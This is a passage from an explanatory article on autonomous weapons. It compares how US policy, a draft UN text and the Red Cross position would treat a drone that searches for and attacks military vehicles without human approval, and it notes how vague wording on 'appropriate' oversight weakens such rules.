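Google's reported wording is also weaker than it looks. If "appropriate" means the same as in the Pentagon's directive, a commander's decisions before launch could count as human oversight. Google would have no right to overrule that interpretation.

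### One drone under three sets of rules

A drone might search 100 square kilometres for up to a day and attack any vehicle its software identifies as military, without human approval. Jamming may cut its link to the operator for hours.

| | US policy (2023) | Draft UN text | Red Cross position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person approve each strike? | No | Not as a general rule | No, but people must judge and control each specific attack |
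| Which vehicles may it attack? | Lawful targets within the approved mission | Lawful targets, with limits on type | Only vehicles that are military by nature |
| How long and how far may it search? | As its commander intends and its tests support | Within limits that suit the context | Briefly, in a small area, with no civilians present |
| What if the link fails? | It may continue if the approved design allows it | Depends on how much control the context requires | It couldn't meet the demand for supervision |
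| Are the rules binding? | On the American armed forces | No, it is a draft | No, it is a proposal for a treaty |

Under American policy, the drone is autonomous because "military vehicles" is a general class, not a group an operator has selected. It isn't defending a base, a ship or other drones, so it needs both senior reviews unless the Deputy Secretary waives them. Officials would have to see evidence that the drone stays within its commander's limits on time and area and works despite decoys and jamming. Teaching it to recognise a new kind of target could require another review if the change went substantially beyond the original approval. If it met these requirements, the drone could lawfully spend the day attacking vehicles that no person had seen.

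The draft UN text could allow the same drone under tighter limits, but how tight depends on what "context-appropriate" means. A government might argue that in an empty desert, a careful commander's decision at dawn is enough for the whole day. That argument would be much weaker near a town, where civilian vehicles could arrive within minutes. Two governments could adopt the same wording and still set different time limits for the same place.

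The Red Cross position would rule out this mission. A day is too long and the area too large for anyone to judge each attack, and the drone might operate unsupervised for hours. The target category would also have to be narrower than "military vehicles" if that included ordinary pickup trucks used by soldiers.

An armed force could redesign the mission to fit. It might send the drone to search only for tanks, for 20 minutes, in a valley just checked for civilians, while an operator watched and could stop it. If jamming cut the link, the drone would have to break off its search. American policy would allow that default but wouldn't generally require it.
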